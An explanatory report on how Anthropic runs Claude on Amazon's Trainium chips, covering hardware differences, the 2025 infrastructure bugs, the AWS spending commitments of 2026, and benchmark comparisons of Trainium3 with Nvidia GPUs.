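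Much of the work comes from differences in how the chips multiply matrices. Patel pointed out in his interview with Sequoia Capital that the chips' matrix units differ in size, which affects the best dimensions for a model. For example, a matrix 192 columns wide needs two passes through Trainium2's 128-wide grid, and the second pass leaves half the grid empty. A chip with units 64 columns wide could process it in three full passes. Anthropic can choose dimensions that suit several chips, but it has to fix them before pretraining, and the kernel programmers must then work with them.

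The networks that connect the chips also differ. Nvidia's fast network connects up to 72 GPUs through switches. Google's connects about 8,000 TPUs without switches, so data may have to pass through other chips. A Trainium2 UltraServer connects 64 chips. The best way to divide Claude across the chips in one system may be slow on another, so engineers may have to plan the division separately for each.

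Even correct programs give slightly different results on different chips. A chip rounds its results as it adds numbers, so adding them in another order can change the last digits. This usually has no effect on the answer, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model chooses and therefore the rest of the answer. Engineers therefore can't require identical answers from every chip. They have to compare the quality of many answers, and a real fault can be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

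Anthropic had this problem in August and early September 2025, when three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* summarizes them:

| Fault | Where it occurred | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in | Routing of requests, with no chip type named | Sonnet 4 |
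| Wrong server settings that corrupted output | TPU servers | Opus and Sonnet models |
| Compiler error in choosing the next token | Google's compiler for TPUs | Haiku 3.5 |

The compiler error produced faulty instructions for a step called approximate top-k, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for nearly two weeks. After calculating a probability for every possible next token, the system picks from only the most likely ones. An approximate method finds them faster than an exact search.

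According to snowan's timeline, the routing error began on August 5. Anthropic announced on September 12, in its incident record *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes of the reported problems and had taken measures against each. The faults overlapped and affected different models, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power at busy times, but Willison (2025) quotes the company's denial that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) noted that the episode drew attention to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

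Anthropic did not trace any of the faults to Trainium. This is weak evidence that Trainium is more reliable, because it covers one short period and an Anthropic employee had earlier found a flaw in Trainium's compiler too. Anthropic's custom kernels skip most of that compiler, which makes compiler errors less likely but mistakes by Anthropic's programmers more likely.

### The commitments of 2026

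In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years. According to Amazon, the agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations, and tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic can get up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, about five times Albergotti's figure for Rainier. The companies expected a significant amount of Trainium3 capacity to come online during 2026 and planned more inference in Asia and Europe. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, described the agreement as a commitment to "run" Anthropic's models on Trainium for the next decade, a word that fits inference better than pretraining.

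Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time and promised up to $20 billion more if the business reached certain milestones. By October its investments totaled $18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon had invested $8 billion before the April agreement, so the total implies that it has invested a further $5 billion since April.

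Anthropic gave a more exact figure for its side of the agreement in its IPO prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports, from the amended version of November 2, that Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay Amazon the difference. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to correct the breach. EconoTimes had reported the same minimum in October. The yearly averages below are Sean's and assume that spending is spread evenly over each contract.

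| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about 12 percent of the $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations that Anthropic had reported by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the average payment to Amazon would cover a little over a quarter of a year's bill. The minimum also covers other AWS spending, including Graviton and perhaps other services, so one cannot tell from it how much Anthropic must spend on Trainium.

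The variety of suppliers gives Anthropic some freedom to move work between them. In its prospectus, Anthropic described a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that decides which work runs on which chips. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD among Anthropic's options. Anthropic wrote that the software took years of significant investment to build. It lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier, but it can move a model only to chips for which engineers have already written and tested a version. The minimum payments also limit the savings, because Anthropic would have to pay the difference if it moved enough work off AWS for its spending to fall below the minimum.

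Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and are also its investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might put their own computing needs first when chips are scarce, and that they could use what they learn about its business and computing requirements to compete with it. Its work with Annapurna may add to this second risk, since advice about a future chip can reveal what kind of model Anthropic expects to run on it. To reduce its dependence on these suppliers, Anthropic has begun leasing data centers through other partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects this program, Anthropic Direct, to receive a growing share of its computing investment.

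On December 2, 2026, Amazon began offering Claude outside its own data centers through AWS AI Factories, systems that AWS installs and operates in a customer's building. The customer provides the space and power, and prompts and answers stay on site. The arrangement is for governments and companies that must keep certain data on their own premises. *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) lists the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras among the interested organizations. AI Factories can contain both Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon did not specify which would run Claude.

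## Trainium against Nvidia GPUs, from early complaints to the tests of late 2026

How much Anthropic uses Trainium for Claude depends partly on how the chip compares with Nvidia's GPUs. Until late 2026, most of the evidence for that comparison came from Amazon's claims and its customers' complaints. SemiAnalysis then tested Trainium3's training software and published an inference benchmark.

### Measuring speed and cost

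A chip's peak rate is the number of operations it could perform each second if its arithmetic units never had to wait. 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra* puts Trainium3's peak rate at 2,517 trillion 8-bit operations a second, roughly half that of the Nvidia chip in GB300 systems. Amazon compensates by linking 144 chips in its largest UltraServer, against 72 in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which gives the whole Trainium system a slightly higher peak rate.

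The achieved rate is a chip's average computing rate, including the time it spends waiting. In inference, it depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares chips on both as well as on peak rate.

Buyers care more about tokens per dollar, which combines a chip's achieved speed with its hourly cost. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Chip Comparison* gives 17,241 tokens a second, or about 62 million an hour, for each chip in Nvidia's older GB200 system. SemiAnalysis estimates the chip's cost at $1.86 an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.030.

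By the same arithmetic, a slower chip can be cheaper to use. Suppose one chip costs $2.31 an hour and processes 20,000 tokens a second, while another costs $1.05 and processes 12,000. A million tokens cost 3.2 cents on the first and 2.4 cents on the second. The second chip is 40 percent slower but a quarter cheaper per token, and it would remain cheaper at any speed above about 9,100 tokens a second.

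Users also notice how fast their own answers arrive. Serving fewer users at a time speeds up each answer but raises the cost per token, so SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* compares chips at the same speed per user. Time to first token, a separate measure, is the delay before an answer begins, while the chip reads the prompt.

### Amazon's claims and its customers' complaints

When AWS launched Trainium2 in December 2024, it advertised 30 to 40 percent better price-performance than its GPU servers of the time, which used Nvidia's H200. Getting 30 percent more work per dollar lowers the cost of a job by 23 percent. AWS sets the rental price of both kinds of server, so the comparison reflects its pricing as well as the chips. According to Network World's *AI demand is so high* (2026), Jassy said in April 2026 that Trainium2 had roughly 30 percent better price-performance than "comparable GPUs" and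 that Trainium3 was another 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2.

AWS offered some customers far more than that. One longtime customer told The Information that AWS had pitched Trainium servers with the computing power of Nvidia's H100s at 25 percent of the price. That would be four times the computing per dollar, so AWS was probably discounting heavily to win customers.

Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* drew on confidential Amazon documents from 2024. According to one, the largest AWS customers used Trainium 0.5 percent as much as Nvidia GPUs in 2023, and Inferentia 2.7 percent as much. Some customers had told Amazon that Inferentia was slower and less cost-efficient than Nvidia's chips. Some of the largest customers refused to switch even when AWS ran short of GPUs, which delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk.

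Amazon's staff repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle. CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools and libraries, which developers have used since 2006. Snowflake, a data company and a major AWS customer, trained its Arctic language model on Nvidia GPUs because it had designed the model around CUDA. Snowflake's chief executive said familiarity with CUDA made it hard to switch chips, especially when switching might bring unexpected results.

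Those documents mostly concerned Inferentia and the first Trainium, which was a weak chip, but complaints continued with Trainium2. *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*, from telecomlive, summarizes a later Business Insider report that cited internal documents. According to those documents, the AI startup Cohere had found both generations of Trainium slower than Nvidia's H100, and its access to Trainium2 was "extremely limited" and often interrupted. Annapurna was investigating the performance problems but had made limited progress. Stability AI, which develops image generators, had similar concerns.

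Amazon responded to the first report by saying that its chips were new and that usage and customer feedback were "growing well". A spokesperson attributed the heavy use of Nvidia chips partly to the number of GPUs AWS had accumulated over a decade, and said that Neuron did not necessarily aim for parity with CUDA. Amazon said it was grateful for the feedback in the later complaints. In March 2025 it told Semafor that customers were waiting for every chip it delivered, and a year later Jassy said Trainium2 was "largely sold out".

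Strong demand does not disprove a complaint about speed, and much of the demand came from Anthropic, which Amazon said would use more than a million Trainium2 chips. But other customers are satisfied too. Amazon cites Decart, which reported four times the performance of conventional chips for generating video in real time, and Splash Music, which cut its training costs by up to half. Decart and Cohere could both be right, because real-time video and a chatbot use a chip differently.

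None of these complaints came from Anthropic. Business Insider listed the company among Trainium's early customers but noted that its investment deal required it to use Amazon's chips. The closest things to complaints are Tom Brown's recollection that some basic functions did not work on the first chip and The Information's report that Anthropic preferred Nvidia servers in 2024. Anthropic has good reason to raise problems privately with a supplier that is also a major investor. Its engineers also write their own kernels, so they avoid some of the software that put other customers off.

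### PyTorch on Trainium

Researchers who wanted to train models on Trainium had to use PyTorch/XLA, an add-on that connected PyTorch to the chip's compiler. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch normally works in "eager" mode and runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, so a researcher can stop after any line and inspect the numbers to find a mistake. PyTorch/XLA instead recorded the operations until the program reached a special marker. The compiler then translated the whole sequence, and the chip ran it.

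Changing the model usually means recompiling it, which slows research. If each compilation takes ten minutes, a researcher who tries 20 variants in a day waits more than three hours.

PyTorch/XLA also lacked PyTorch's standard tools for spreading training over many chips, as Chen and Patel explain. Researchers had to learn separate tools written for XLA and add markers throughout their code. According to Amazon documents from 2024, Meta, Netflix and other companies had asked Neuron to support fully sharded data parallel and would not "even consider" training on Trainium without it. This method divides a model's weights among the chips and gathers each layer's weights only when the chips need them. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB, too much for one Trainium2 chip, but when the weights are divided among 64 chips, each stores only about 2 GB.

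AWS's remedy is TorchNeuron, which lets PyTorch use Trainium directly. AWS opened it to all developers as a public beta and released it as open source on October 19, 2026, according to *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026). TorchNeuron runs in eager mode and supports PyTorch's standard tools, and researchers can still compile a model for speed once they have settled on a design. In principle, developers can move a program from Nvidia chips to Trainium just by replacing "cuda" with "neuron" where the program names the chip.

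SemiAnalysis's engineers tried the software on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks that October. Chen and Patel called the experience "great" despite a couple of bugs, and they found Neuron's profiler much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. They considered the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem" but expected it to improve quickly. AWS had hired the engineer who led the equivalent project for Google's TPUs, and it used up to 80,000 processor cores for automated testing.

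Two good weeks with the software suggest that AWS has removed one reason to do research on other chips, though they don't establish that training costs less on Trainium3 than on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's kernel programmers may gain little from TorchNeuron, which Chen and Patel describe as meant for everyone else. If Anthropic's researchers work in PyTorch, they could use it to test new model designs on Trainium before anyone has written kernels for those designs.

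### The inference test of November 2026

SemiAnalysis has measured inference more thoroughly, using an open-source benchmark that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced in *AgentX*. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to read files, run tools and edit code over many steps. At each step, the agent sends the model the whole conversation so far and gets back a short reply, so the benchmark's prompts grow as they would in real use.

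The first recordings came from 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Most of the input repeats the previous request, so the server can reuse its stored calculations. Quilici and colleagues put the reused share at more than 95 percent, which would leave about 7,000 new tokens to process in a request of median length. The benchmark's cost per token counts all tokens, including reused ones, so it is far lower than the cost per output token.

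The Trainium3 test ran the sessions on GLM-5.2/5.3, a model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese developer Z.ai, using the open-source inference software vLLM. At four bits each, the weights take up 372 GB, so they alone need at least three Trainium3 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that a large cloud company pays $1.05 an hour to own and run each Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for each GB300. It then compared tokens per dollar at different speeds per user, using the speed that at least nine in ten users would get.

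Trainium3 outperformed the GB300 per dollar at every speed Faisal lists. Multiplying that advantage by the ratio of their hourly costs, 1.05 to 2.31, gives the speed of one Trainium3 chip relative to one GB300 chip.

| Tokens per second for each user | Trainium3's tokens per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's tokens per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
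| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The third row explains how EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) could report both a 4 percent lead for Trainium3 and 2.28 times the performance per dollar. The article did not say what the 4 percent measured, but the figure matches Trainium3's lead in throughput per chip at its best point. At the other speeds in the table, the GB300's throughput per chip was about 1 to 11 percent higher. Nearly all of Trainium3's advantage in performance per dollar therefore comes from its lower hourly cost.

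Matching the GB300 chip for chip is still a good result for a chip with half the peak 8-bit rate. SemiAnalysis partly credited how the software divides the model among chips. GLM sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, an average expert handles one token in 32, so a chip may read an expert's weights from memory and use them on very few tokens. Spreading the experts over many chips lets each expert receive tokens from a larger pool, so the chip does more work with each weight it reads. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) also found that Trainium3 could use its full memory bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not.

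Amazon's estimated cost advantage may not carry over to Anthropic. A cloud company that buys a GB300 pays Nvidia's profit margin, while Amazon makes Trainium3 for itself. Anthropic rents from AWS at whatever price the two companies have agreed. If AWS charged $1.80 an hour for Trainium3 and $3.00 for a GB300, the best-case advantage would shrink from 2.28 times to about 1.7 times. Anthropic also has a strong alternative in Google's TPUs. Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis found TPUs and Trainium both delivered 1.2 to 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs.

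Trainium3 took longer to return the first token. At peak performance, nine in ten requests received it within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300, according to EconoTimes. At 250 tokens a second, a 444-token reply takes another 1.8 seconds, so a user at those limits would wait 6.3 seconds for the full reply on Trainium3 and 3.6 seconds on the GB300. The difference hardly matters for a long answer, but it adds up for a coding agent that makes many short requests in a row. Chen and colleagues considered Trainium3 "very competitive" in total response time but agreed that the time to first token needed to improve.

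They also found that only Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system beat Trainium3 on cost. Faisal wrote that, by Nvidia's own figures, Vera Rubin processes 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Nvidia has separately advertised that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results when Pulse 2.0 reported them in *NVIDIA*. "Up to" gains usually come from the speed per user at which the older system does worst, so a provider should expect a smaller gain on average.

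The Trainium3 results are not fully independent either. Amazon submitted them, and SemiAnalysis labeled them an "official preview" that could change. Chen and colleagues thanked Annapurna's staff, including Diamant, for teaching them the architecture and helping to validate their experiments. Such help is common, since a chip's designers know best how to use it, but it makes the test more likely to show Trainium3 at its best. The benchmark is open source, so anyone with the hardware can rerun it.

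SemiAnalysis did not test Claude or training. The recorded sessions resemble Claude's daily work, but Claude has a different architecture from GLM and runs on Anthropic's own software instead of vLLM. Anthropic's kernels might increase Trainium3's advantage, or its GPU programmers might have achieved equal gains on Nvidia's chips. The results also provide little evidence about Trainium2, the only Trainium chip in Project Rainier when AWS completed it.

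### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

Within days of the test, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system for generating answers faster. It pairs Trainium3, which processes the prompt, with a new chip that generates the answer and keeps its data in SRAM, a fast type of memory built into the chip itself (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Network World reported that Amazon had earlier arranged a similar split with the chip company Cerebras, whose CS-3 system generated the answers.

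Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its own open-weight model, not with Claude. Ergo produced 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the new chip. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion for each token, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). At one byte per weight, producing 2,200 tokens a second for one user would require reading 121 trillion bytes a second, unless the software produced several tokens per reading. A Trainium3 chip can read 4.9 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so this would take about 25 chips reading at full speed and losing no time exchanging results. SRAM is much faster but holds far less data, so a large model needs many chips that rely on it.

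Trainium3SR speeds up the part of inference that Trainium3 already handled well. Trainium3 still has to process the prompt, so the first token will arrive sooner only if moving the rest of the work to Trainium3SR leaves Trainium3 more time for prompts. Trainium3SR entered limited preview on December 1, 2026, and Amazon promised more capacity over the following months.

Observers disagreed that week about Amazon's position in AI chips. The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* said AWS had been a "laggard" in the area. Xie and colleagues wrote that Amazon had "finally proven itself", a verdict based largely on their own firm's tests. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside companies in 2027, which would let buyers compare it with Nvidia's chips in their own data centers.

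Trainium4 is also due in 2027. Amazon announced it in December 2025 with a goal of at least six times Trainium3's performance. A year later, Amazon said the chip had already exceeded its performance goals, Dotson reported. In April 2026 Jassy expected broad availability in about 18 months, or around October 2027, and said customers had already reserved a significant part of the capacity.
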